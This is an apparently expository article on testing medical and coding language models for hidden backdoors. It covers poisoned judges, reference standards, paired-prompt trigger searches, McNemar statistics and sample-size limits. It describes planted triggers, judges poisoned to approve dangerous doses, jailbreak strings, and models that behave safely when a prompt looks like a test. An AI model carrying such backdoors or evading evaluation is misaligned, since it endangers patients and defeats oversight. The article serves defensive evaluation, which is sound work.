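In the main experiment, the attacker had to control both the judge and the candidate, because the candidate had to write the trigger. This demanding condition isn't always necessary. When Tong and colleagues put the trigger in the question, the judge gave the top mark to 60% of answers. A judge of medication advice reads the patient's note, so a brand name in the note could trigger its backdoor whichever model had answered. If the judge then approved every dose, both versions of the medication model would score 85.75% on the test with 50 brand-name notes, and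 the hospital couldn't tell them apart.

Two findings suggest defences. The poisoned judge gave the poisoned candidate's answers an average mark of 4.9, while GPT-4o-mini gave them about 1.6, so a second judge of different origin would have exposed the problem. Tong and colleagues also averaged the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model, one that gave marks and one that chose between pairs of answers. The merged judge never gave the attacker's answers the top mark, and its agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose to 53.8%. The averaging probably works by diluting what each judge learned in fine-tuning. It would be less likely to help if the base model were poisoned, because both judges would inherit the poison, but the study did not test this.

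### Why checking only the disagreements fails

Experts are expensive, so evaluators may want to consult them only when the model and the judge disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They give everyone a new test and an imperfect comparison test, use a better test only when the two disagree, and correct the results accordingly.

In its statistical guidance on studies of diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects the practice of using a better test to recheck only the cases where a new test and a comparison test disagree. It illustrates the error with an example of 220 people, in which the two tests agree on 211 and disagree on 9. The better test shows that the new test was right in 8 of those 9 cases. Revising the comparison results to match the better test raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, or 219 of the 220 people.

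However, the two tests were both wrong about the same 7 people, 6 of whom were ill. Because the tests agreed, nobody re-examined these people, and all 7 results still count as correct. The new test's sensitivity appears to be 98% (45 of 46), but it found only 44 of the 51 ill people, or 86%. Corrections can only turn disagreements into agreements, so they never lower the new test's score. The FDA notes that the apparent agreement would improve even if a coin flip replaced the better test.

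Discrepant analysis misses every dangerous dose if the judge was poisoned in the same way as the model. In the test with 50 brand-name notes, the poisoned model gets about 142 of the other 950 notes wrong. If the judge grades those 950 notes correctly, the pharmacists re-examine the 142 ordinary mistakes but none of the 50 dangerous doses, because the judge has approved them all.

According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate requires a true reference standard for the disagreements and for at least some of the agreements. The hospital would therefore need pharmacists to check a random sample of the answers the judge approved. If they checked 50 of the roughly 858 approved answers, they would expect to find about three dangerous doses and have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Such a small sample is enough only because the test contains so many triggered notes.

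Some researchers do use disagreements carefully. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test matched the new one in 64% of 86 disagreements. The researchers reported this figure but left the original results unchanged, because the third test was imperfect and they had used it only on disputed samples.

### Building a better reference

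Medical researchers have several ways to construct a reference when no single one is good enough, but all of them depend on assumptions that a backdoor can break.

In an expert panel, several specialists examine the evidence on each case and decide together whether the condition is present. This works if the panel is usually right and, as Stahlmann and colleagues stress, doesn't know the index test's result. The FDA also advises settling the panel's criteria before researchers collect any samples. For the medication model, pharmacists would read each note and write down an acceptable range of doses before seeing the model's answer. They can still make mistakes, especially about rare drugs, but those mistakes are unlikely to match the errors the attacker chose.

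A composite reference standard combines several tests by a fixed rule, for example that a patient has the disease if either of two tests is positive. This rule finds cases one test alone would miss, but it also includes the false positives of both. In the typhoid example, adding a second reference test with many false positives lowered the index test's apparent sensitivity from 80% to 52.5%, even though all the errors were independent. When the index test and the original reference missed the same patients, the composite removed most of the resulting inflation, giving an apparent sensitivity of 53.2% instead of 96%. It did not prevent inflation when the index test shared its errors with the added test, and at a correlation of 0.7 the apparent sensitivity rose to 75.4%.

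The hospital could count a dose as harmful if either a pharmacist or a table of dose limits rejected it. A poisoned judge added as a third check could raise false alarms but couldn't overrule the other two. Under a majority rule, two judges poisoned in the same way could outvote the pharmacist.

**Latent class models** estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests without deciding which of them is right. The true state of each case is "latent", meaning that nobody observes it, and a statistical model infers it from the pattern of results. Hui and Walter published the best-known version in 1980. Suppose two judges label outputs from two hospital wards as harmful or harmless. If p is the share of harmful outputs in a ward, the chance that both judges call an output harmful is:

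p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

There are similar expressions for the other three combinations of labels. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that this design has six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of harmful outputs in each ward. Each ward supplies four counts, of which three are independent because the total is fixed. The two wards together give six independent counts, enough to solve for the six unknowns.

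*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the assumptions. The condition must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors must be independent once the true state is fixed. Two judges with the same backdoor violate the last assumption. Both label the triggered outputs harmless, as they do thousands of outputs that really are harmless, and the counts don't distinguish the two groups. Under the model, their agreement would count as evidence that both judges were right.

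Analysts can add a term for shared errors, but they need to know which tests share them, and the extra unknown requires another test or population. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, two of which shared errors. Standard checks identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly identified the other pair in half or more of the sets. Ignoring the shared errors typically inflated the estimated sensitivity of those two tests by about 9 percentage points. The FDA notes that different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different estimates, and recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions. Latent class models may help a hospital compare judges with unrelated, ordinary faults, but they are a poor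 way to look for a backdoor.

Follow-up uses what happens later as the reference standard. This works only if the condition shows itself within the follow-up period and someone records it. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of brain scans for early multiple sclerosis in which average follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years. Studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate the scans' sensitivity and underestimate their specificity, presumably because some patients who would develop the disease had not yet done so.

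Patients' outcomes are a useful check because shared training data can't influence them. But a hospital can't give patients suspect doses to see what happens. Its old records show how patients fared on the doses doctors prescribed, which is little evidence of how they would have fared on a different dose recommended by the model. Checking outcomes is more practical for code, because a developer can run a program on an isolated computer and record what it does.

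### Checking statements against a knowledge graph

The knowledge-graph screen that Alber and colleagues proposed doesn't rely on a model's opinion. It compares medical text with a database of concepts and the relationships between them. According to the paper's supplement, it works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical statements from a passage and writes each as a triplet of origin, relationship and target, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache".
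2. An embedding model, which turns phrases into lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, finds the nearest matching concepts and relationship in the graph. "Lung cancer" can then match "lung carcinoma".
3. The screen looks up the matched triplet. If the graph contains it, the statement passes, and if not, the screen treats it as potentially harmful.
4. For negative statements, it reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph does not list aspirin as a treatment for that kind of stroke.

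The team used a graph called BIOS, which an algorithm had compiled from PubMed's medical abstracts and articles. After they removed synonyms, the graph held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. They also tried the UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, but it captured only about 11% of the true relationships. For instance, it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

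The screen with BIOS caught 91.9% of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is another name for positive predictive value. The two figures therefore imply the precision:

precision = F1 × sensitivity ÷ (2 × sensitivity − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 ÷ (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

One in five flagged passages was therefore harmless. The supplement also reports that the screen classified 78.1% of all passages correctly with BIOS and 69.9% with the UMLS. The last row of the table shows the specificity calculated from these figures.

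| | BIOS | UMLS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.9% | 94.5% |
| Precision | 80.3% | 72.1% |
| F1 | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| Specificity (calculated) | about 44% | about 8% |

The same calculation shows that about 71% of the test passages were harmful. A screen that flagged every passage would have had a precision of 71% and an F1 of 83%, so an F1 of 85.7% is only about three points better. The UMLS version came close to flagging everything because its graph contained few true relationships, so it rejected most true statements. This also explains why its sensitivity was higher than the BIOS version's.

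The low specificity would matter a great deal in a hospital. If 1% of 10,000 passages were harmful, the screen with BIOS would flag about 92 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,600 harmless ones. A flag would raise the probability that a passage was harmful from 1% to only 1.6%. A pass would be more informative, lowering it to about 0.2%.

One of the team's tests gave an F1 of 99.3%, but its true statements were triplets taken from the graph and its false statements were shuffled triplets missing from the graph. The graph was therefore both the test and the reference, which is an extreme form of incorporation bias. The result shows that the matching works well on tidy triplets, but not whether the graph is correct or complete.

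The graph's main advantage over a judge is that it can't share a backdoor in the suspect model's weights. But the screen still depends on GPT-4 to extract the statements it checks, and GPT-4 is instructed to leave out vague ones, so those are never checked. The graph also comes from PubMed, which supplied most of the medical text in the dataset that Alber and colleagues used to train their models, so an error in the literature could affect both the graph and the models. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could use text from a language model to corrupt graphs built from medical literature.

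The screen would not help with the medication model. The relationships that Alber and colleagues list include "may treat", "may cause" and "contraindication", but none concerns dose size. If the poisoned model recommended ten times the right dose of a suitable drug, the screen would still pass the statement that the drug may treat the illness.

### Choosing and recording the reference

A reference for the medication model should therefore have a different origin from the model and cover the error being checked for. A table of maximum doses by weight and kidney function, which pharmacists compile from official drug labels, meets both conditions. A simple program can compare every recommended dose with the table. This check will miss a dose that is within the limits but wrong for a particular patient, so pharmacists still need to review a sample of the recommendations. If the hospital also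 wants to use a model as a judge, it should choose one with a different base model, developer and fine-tuning data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* likewise advises developers and health systems to check outputs against biomedical knowledge bases as one of several safeguards.

The best way to check code is usually to run it. The test should examine which files the program opens and which computers it contacts, as well as its result. People or a model from another family should write the tests, because the suspect model may leave out the check that its own code would fail.

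Experts who judge answers should treat the triggered and untriggered versions of a note the same way, without knowing which is which. The hospital can shuffle the versions and hide which model produced each answer. Ideally, different pharmacists should judge the two versions of a note, or the same pharmacist should judge them some weeks apart, so that nobody recognises the pair.

Evaluators should also report results in terms that reflect the quality of the reference. The FDA reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a true reference standard and otherwise recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". It discourages reporting overall agreement alone. In one of its examples, two tests each agree with the comparison method on 552 of 572 people (96.5%), but one detects 40 of the method's 59 positive cases and the other detects 40 of 41. Likewise,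 a score from a model judge is a rate of agreement with that judge, and the evaluator should name the judge when reporting the score.

For every item, the evaluator should record who or what decided the right answer, and whether that judge had seen the suspect model's output first. If the judge was a model, the record should include its version and base model. The original verdict should stay in the record even if someone later overrules it. If a judge turns out to be poisoned, the hospital can then find all the answers it marked and have them marked again.

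## How can a test set be built to bring out a hidden trigger?

Even a perfect table of maximum doses can't expose a backdoor if no test note triggers it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests the wrong city. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. A tester would have to guess that phrase, and can do so systematically by adding many plausible triggers to otherwise identical prompts.

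### Harmful behaviours and candidate triggers

The tester first lists the harmful behaviours to look for, because the prompts have to give each one a chance to appear. For the medication model, the list might include overdoses, ignored allergies and a preference for one manufacturer. To catch an ignored allergy, some of the notes must mention one. Similarly, if a tester put "Quartz ledger:" before questions that contained no suggestion for the model to agree with, the backdoor would stay hidden.

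The next step is to list candidate triggers from the model's field. Drug names can come from public catalogues. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes 6,961 brand names for 2,271 generic drugs from RxNorm, an American catalogue. *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) uses a Health Canada list with 5,744 entries for approved products. The hospital can add dates, the names of doctors and nearby hospitals, and the headings its software puts in every note. For a coding model, the list would include software packages, file paths, companies and well-known projects.

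Testers can choose test cases by asking what an attacker would want to damage. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open models to repair security flaws correctly in any program, but to add a harmless marker line when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. On 941 test prompts, the models added the line to every Linux kernel repair and to no other repair, even in the kernels of other operating systems. They recognised Linux from its file paths and coding style, without any special word. A test set would have caught all five models if it included Linux kernel code, and none otherwise.

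It also helps to know which triggers attackers can easily use. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) trained a separate poisoned model for each candidate phrase. Phrases that look like part of a prompt template, such as "Answer Choices: (A)", worked best. The planted behaviour appeared on about 94% to 95% of prompts with the phrase and on 0% to 18% of those without it. Stock medical phrases such as "presents to the emergency department" worked badly because the behaviour also appeared on 28% to 29% of prompts without them, nearly as often as in a model poisoned without any trigger (32%). Ordinary testing would probably reveal it. The fixed wording that the hospital's software wraps around each note therefore belongs near the top of the list. Brand names belong there too, because a rare one might not cause the behaviour to appear on other prompts as a stock phrase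 does.

### Pairs that differ only in the candidate

For each candidate trigger, the tester writes pairs of prompts that differ only in that candidate. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) took 100 prompts containing a trigger and removed it to make 100 clean ones, so that both groups had the same topics and phrasing. Real notes that name a rare brand could differ from other notes in many ways. The patients might be sicker, for example, which would make the right dose harder to find. In a pair, the patient's weight, kidney function and illness stay the same, and only the drug's name changes.

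The tester should score both halves with the same dose table and the same model settings. For a coding agent, the tester must also confirm that the candidate trigger reached the model. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), the trigger is a phrase that the agent comes across while it works, as a filename or inside a file. The researchers gave the agent harmless tasks, such as listing and explaining the files in a project, and counted only the trials in which the agent had come across the phrase. If they had counted every trial, an agent that never opened the file would have looked safe.

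Replacing a generic drug name with a brand name can change the correct answer. A patient might take a slow-release brand once a day but the ordinary generic tablet three times a day. When Gallifant and colleagues swapped generic names for brand names in exam questions, two physicians removed questions in which the swap introduced an error or an ambiguity. Removing them is the simplest solution, but an attacker who expects testers to drop slow-release brands can choose one as the trigger. Keeping both versions of the question and giving each its own correct dose is safer. The tester then compares whether the model answered each version correctly, rather than whether it gave the same dose twice. One version may be harder than the other, so the tester also needs to compare the results with those of a clean model.

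If the two names are truly interchangeable, the tester can begin without an answer key, because the model should give the same dose for both. This check would miss an error about the drug that affects both names equally.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose each pair has one half with the generic name and one with a brand name. Pairs where the model is right both times or wrong both times don't show whether the name made a difference. The informative ones are the discordant pairs, where the model is right once and wrong once. Let b be the number of pairs in which it is right only with the generic name, and c the number in which it is right only with the brand. If the name has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses this fact. With n = b + c, the chance of a result at least as bad for the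 brand is:

p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example in which doctors tested 21 children for oversensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. The result stayed the same in 13 children, while seven developed the problem and one lost it. The chance of getting at least seven heads in eight coin tosses is 9 ÷ 256, or 3.5%. Doubling it to allow for a change in either direction gives 7.0%.

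Fagerland and colleagues consider this exact version too cautious and prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example, it gives 3.9% instead of 7.0%. But they checked it at the usual 5% threshold, and a search through many names needs a much stricter one. The exact version is safer here because it guarantees the false-alarm rate at any threshold.

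Pairing also removes much of the noise from comparisons between models. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used the exact test at Amazon to check whether methods for running models more efficiently had made them less accurate. One method lowered a model's accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 0.44 points, too large to be confident that accuracy had fallen. Comparing the answers question by question reduced the standard error to 0.19 points.

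Some results normally differ between runs even if the model hasn't changed. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model again, or on different hardware, rounding errors changed the score on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. They recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, because these use compute without adding information. In one benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions had the same result in all ten of their slightly randomised runs.

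Half of this advice is wrong for a backdoor test. More efficient ways of running a model mostly change answers that were already uncertain, but a trigger can make the model fail on a note it otherwise always gets right. The best notes to use are therefore those it reliably answers correctly with the generic name, because a failure on them is rarely due to chance. Notes it always gets wrong are useless for finding a drop in accuracy. The pharmacists should choose the notes based on earlier runs. If they used the results of the run in the comparison, they would include some notes that the model had answered correctly by luck, and every brand name would appear to lower accuracy slightly.

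The test as described detects only names that make answers worse. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a model that does little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions until its trigger appears, then answers competently. To find a model like that, the tester has to also look for improvements.

### Forty brand names

Suppose manufacturers sell one common drug under 40 interchangeable brand names, and one of these is the medication model's trigger. The pharmacists write 50 notes with a blank where the drug's name goes. They run each note through the model once with the generic name and once with each brand name, for a total of 50 + 40 × 50 = 2,050 answers. The poisoned version gets 43 of the 50 generic notes right, close to its usual 85%. The table shows its results for the trigger and for a typical harmless brand.

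| Brand | Right both times | Right only with generic (b) | Right only with brand (c) | Wrong both times | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0 | 43 | 0 | 7 | 1 in 8.8 trillion |
| Harmless | 39 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 34% |

With 40 brands and a threshold of 5% for each, even a clean model could produce two false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of brands, which gives 0.125%. To meet that threshold, a brand needs at least ten discordant pairs, all in the harmful direction, because the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.098%. The trigger has 43 such pairs.

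The correction requires few extra pairs, since each additional pair in the harmful direction halves p. If the hospital tested all 6,961 brands from RxNorm, the minimum would rise only from 10 pairs to 18. Writing suitable notes for 2,271 different drugs would be far more work. But the method depends on the backdoor firing consistently. A backdoor that fired on a tenth of the notes would produce only about four discordant pairs for its brand.

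The average over all 40 brands would fall by only about two points, so the pharmacists need to look at each brand separately. As an alternative to the Bonferroni correction, Kübler and colleagues offer a "max drop" test, which takes the worst of several comparisons and simulates how bad the worst would be by chance. In their experiments, it was the best at detecting harm confined to one task. But the simulation treats the comparisons as independent, and these are not, because all 40 brands are compared with the same 50 generic answers. The Bonferroni correction does not require independence.

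If a brand fails, the pharmacists should repeat the comparison with new notes. This second test has only one candidate, so it needs no correction.

### Enrichment and reweighting

The trigger appears in 1 of every 40 brand-name notes in this test, but in only 1 of every 2,000 real notes at the hospital. Adding cases from a rare group is called enrichment. It makes the failure visible, but the overall score no longer measures performance in daily use.

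Medical researchers deal with this in a nested case-control study. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, demonstrated the method on 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. An ultrasound examination had served as the reference standard for all of them, and 289 had a clot. The team kept all 289 and drew random samples of the other 1,006, then examined how well a blood test called D-dimer identified the clots. When a sample contained 289 patients without a clot, the test was abnormal in 271 of the patients with a clot and typically in 178 of those without. Taken at face value, 271 of 449 abnormal results were correct, or 60%. But each sampled patient without a clot stood for 1,006 ÷ 289, or 3.48, such patients in the full group. The corrected figure is:

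271 ÷ (271 + 3.48 × 178) ≈ 30%

This matches the result for all 1,295 patients. Researchers running an ordinary case-control study can't make the correction, because they don't know how large a population their healthy volunteers represent.

The hospital can count how many of its stored notes name each brand, so it can reweight in the same way. It multiplies the accuracy in each group of notes by that group's share of daily notes and adds the results. For the poisoned version, this changes the 80.75% from the earlier test with 50 brand-name notes to 0.9995 × 85% + 0.0005 × 0%, or 84.96%.

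That is a fair estimate of daily accuracy, but it hides the backdoor again. The hospital should report it alongside the result for each group, including the group with 0 correct out of 50. If a trigger hasn't appeared yet, such as a future date, only the group's result is useful, because the records don't show what share of cases to weight it by.

### Names that fail for innocent reasons

A brand name can lower a model's accuracy without any poisoning. In Gallifant and colleagues' experiment, replacing generic drug names with brand names lowered accuracy by 4% on average. For Llama-3-70B, a large open model, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet when asked directly, the larger models could match brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time.

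Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions with the original names. They found overlapping text from 99% of MedQA's test questions in a public training dataset, compared with 34% for MedMCQA. Yet accuracy fell more on MedMCQA, so memorisation isn't an obvious explanation. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), which summarises research on the open model Olmo 3, suggests another possibility. For 12% to 18% of the drugs tested, the model seemed to work out the answer from part of the name, such as the ending "-pril" or "-olol". Brand names usually lack those endings, so a swap could remove the clue.

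The hospital therefore needs controls. A matched clean control shows whether ordinary fine-tuning produces the same errors, and the base model shows which errors existed before fine-tuning. The pharmacists can also try changes that should have no effect, such as a different patient surname or an invented brand name next to the generic name. The table gives the most likely explanations when a real brand name causes wrong doses.

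| Models that fail on the brand | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the suspect model | Poisoned fine-tuning data |
| The suspect and the matched control, but not the base model | A fault in the ordinary fine-tuning data |
| All three | Poor knowledge of the brand, or poison already in the base model |

A suspect model may still be backdoored even if its base model fails in the same way, because backdoors from pretraining can survive fine-tuning. The comparison is more informative when the base model doesn't show the failure. Mada's base models never added the extra line, so the behaviour must have come from the fine-tuning.

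If the hospital has no matched control, the other 39 brands can partly serve as one. A model that is generally weak on brand names should get a few notes wrong for many brands, rather than every note that mentions one particular brand. The pharmacists can also write the generic name in brackets after the brand. This gives the missing information to a model that merely didn't recognise the brand, but a simple trigger on the brand name would still fire.

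### ToxScreen's search through 24,000 tokens

Hughes and colleagues ran a much larger candidate search on their backdoored chat models. For each setting, they took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary as candidates and added the planted trigger to them. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, which produced roughly 3.6 million answers per setting, and ranked the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

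Hughes and colleagues also tested three methods that use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the model's output. These methods build a string step by step to make a harmful answer more likely. They never found the trigger, but they kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that can make even an unpoisoned model misbehave.

Simple guessing did better partly because the experiment made it easier. The candidates always included the trigger, and the team inserted it at the position used in training, either before or after the request. A real tester wouldn't know the position or whether the candidates included the trigger. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include any given token less than a fifth of the time. Testing every single token would still be feasible, with about five times the computation. But there are more than 16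 billion two-token sequences, so a tester looking for longer triggers would need a list of plausible phrases.

Many high-scoring candidates were also general jailbreaks. In one of the Llama-3.1-8B models, half of the harmless candidates made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random candidates changed the verdict from unsafe to safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. A high score shows that a string can bring out the behaviour, but not that someone planted the string. The matched controls helped here too, because the clean safety classifiers had no outlier comparable to the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues also found that a measurement of the model's internal response separated most jailbreaks from triggers.

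A tester whose list lacks the exact trigger might still find it if it is based on meaning, because such a trigger can spread to related names. The team trained a Llama model to stop refusing harmful requests when they contained various phrases for Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama then worked as well, on up to 97% of requests. An attacker can probably prevent this spread by including near misses among the clean training examples. Mada did so with other operating systems' kernels, and the behaviour didn't spread to them.

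### Political words in coding prompts

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, uses a similar design to test DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model released to the public in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added phrases unrelated to the code to the model's general instructions. Some phrases described the customer, such as "for a financial institution", and others added a place or group, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". The researchers tested 121 configurations and sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the downloaded model directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers.

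Without the added phrases, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

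The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each configuration produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers and the two sets are treated as independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time, or in one or two of 120 comparisons. A paired analysis might give a clearer result, but CrowdStrike didn't publish the results for each task. Several politically sensitive phrases had the same effect, which is more persuasive evidence.

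A language model judged the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person also scored. Place names can appear in the code, so a stricter test would remove them before judging. Refusals also need their own category, because if they were dropped from the count, the Falun Gong results would cover a different mix of tasks from the baseline.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect, but considers it unlikely that anyone deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have accidentally linked these words with negative behaviour in general. Even when a paired test shows that a word changes the answers, it can't show whether anyone intended the change.

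### Triggers that paired items reach poorly

Paired items work best for words, names and topics that a tester can list. They can also cover writing styles if the tester rewrites the same note in each style. Triggers that combine conditions are much harder to find. One backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* makes a model favour redistribution of wealth only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy, so testing either condition alone would not reveal it. The 6,961 brand names form about 24 million pairs, and testing each pair in 50 notes would require the hospital to collect 1.2 billion answers.

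With only a few conditions, the tester can try every combination. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) did this with instructions about output format, persona and urgency, giving five models the same 164 coding problems under all 27 combinations and comparing the results with McNemar's test. When there are too many conditions for this, the tester can put many possible triggers into one prompt. A note that lists ten drugs contains 45 pairs of names, and if the model gives a wrong dose, the pharmacists can remove drugs from the note until they find the cause. But drugs interact, so adding one may rightly change the dose of another.

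Long conversations take a lot of testing. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes a backdoor that fires once the input reaches a certain length, which can happen in a long conversation without the user doing anything unusual. A tester who thinks of length can add harmless text to one input in each pair, but if the trigger depends on what the user said twenty messages earlier, the tester has far more possibilities to try.

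Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on the model's awareness of its situation the most dangerous, but they didn't test any. A model might behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test, and then both halves of every pair would produce a safe answer. The hospital could make the test more like real use by running the model on live notes for a few weeks while doctors prescribe without seeing its doses. But if the model also handles later notes on the same patients, it could detect from them that nobody follows its advice.

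### Keeping part of the set secret

An attacker who can read the test set can train the model to answer its notes safely, or choose a trigger it doesn't include. Even without an attacker, published questions tend to end up in training data. Gallifant and colleagues withheld their full set of altered questions for this reason and let people test models through a public leaderboard.

The hospital can publish its method and a few sample pairs while keeping the remaining notes and some of the candidates secret. It should run the suspect model on its own computers where possible, because sending the notes to the model's developer would reveal them. A supplier who submits repeated versions and sees the score for each brand can also learn which names the hospital checks. The hospital should therefore give suppliers only an overall verdict and replace some of the notes and names after each round.

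## How many test cases are needed, and can any number be enough?

A list of candidate triggers covers only those somebody thought of. Testers can detect any other trigger only if it happens to appear in a test case.

### The chance of meeting a trigger

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction p of all inputs and the tester draws n inputs at random. Each input lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so all n lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting it at least once is:

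1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the medication model, p is 1 in 2,000.

| Random notes tested | Triggered notes expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,990 | 3 | 95% |
| 9,210 | 4.6 | 99% |

The hospital's test of 1,000 notes therefore has a 61% chance of containing no triggered note. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) approximates the number of cases needed as ln(1/η) ÷ p, where p is the chance that a case contains the trigger and η is the chance of a miss that the tester will accept. If the trigger is ten times as rare, the tester needs ten times as many cases.

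Testers can include the trigger in a test set and still miss the backdoor. The model would get about 900 of the 5,990 notes wrong for ordinary reasons, so three more wrong answers would go unnoticed. The pharmacists need a failure that stands out, such as a dose above the maximum in the hospital's table. We can assume for now that the clean version never exceeds that maximum and that the poisoned version always does when the note names the brand.

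### The rule of three

Most tests for a rare failure end without finding one. The hospital can still ask how high the failure rate might be. If the true rate is p, a test of n random cases finds no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the pharmacists test 1,000 notes and see no excessive dose, the upper bound is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%, which is six times the brand's true frequency. In a hospital that processes 100,000 notes a year, the bound allows for up to 300 excessive doses, while the poisoned version would produce about 50. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million notes with no excessive dose. A single excessive dose would raise the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of notes tested, but examining that note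 should then take priority over calculating the bound.

The rule bounds the model's failure rate per note, which is the trigger's frequency multiplied by the attack success rate. If the backdoor fired on only a tenth of the notes that name the brand, the failure rate would be 1 in 20,000, and it would take about 59,900 notes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The bound also holds only while new notes resemble the tested ones. Suppose the hospital signs a contract with the brand's manufacturer and the name starts to appear in 1 in 20 notes. Srivastava proves that no analysis of the old test can then be dependable. Let n be the number of test cases, ε the trigger's share of them, δ its share in use, and L the amount by which the trigger raises the error rate. Any estimate of the error rate in use will be off by an average of at least δL(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ 4 for at least one of the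 two models, clean or poisoned. With 1,000 old notes, that minimum is 0.05 × 0.85 × 0.61 ÷ 4, or about 0.6 percentage points. The poisoned model's actual loss of accuracy would be 4.25 points.

### Four ways to choose the notes

The hospital can do better than random sampling if it has some idea of what the trigger looks like. Suppose its stored notes name 1,000 brands, and the 100 rarest, including the trigger, appear in 5% of notes.

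| Plan | How the hospital chooses notes | Triggered notes expected in 1,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Each stored note is equally likely | 0.5 | 39% |
| Stratified | One random note for each brand | 1 | 100% |
| Importance sampling | Half from notes that name one of the 100 rarest brands, half from the rest | 5 | 99% |
| Adaptive | One note for each brand, then more for brands that got a wrong dose | 1, then 4 more in the next 180 | 100% |

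Simple random sampling estimates how often the model fails in current use. It works equally well whether the trigger is a brand, a heading or an odd turn of phrase, provided they are equally common. A clean result does not prove that no backdoor exists.

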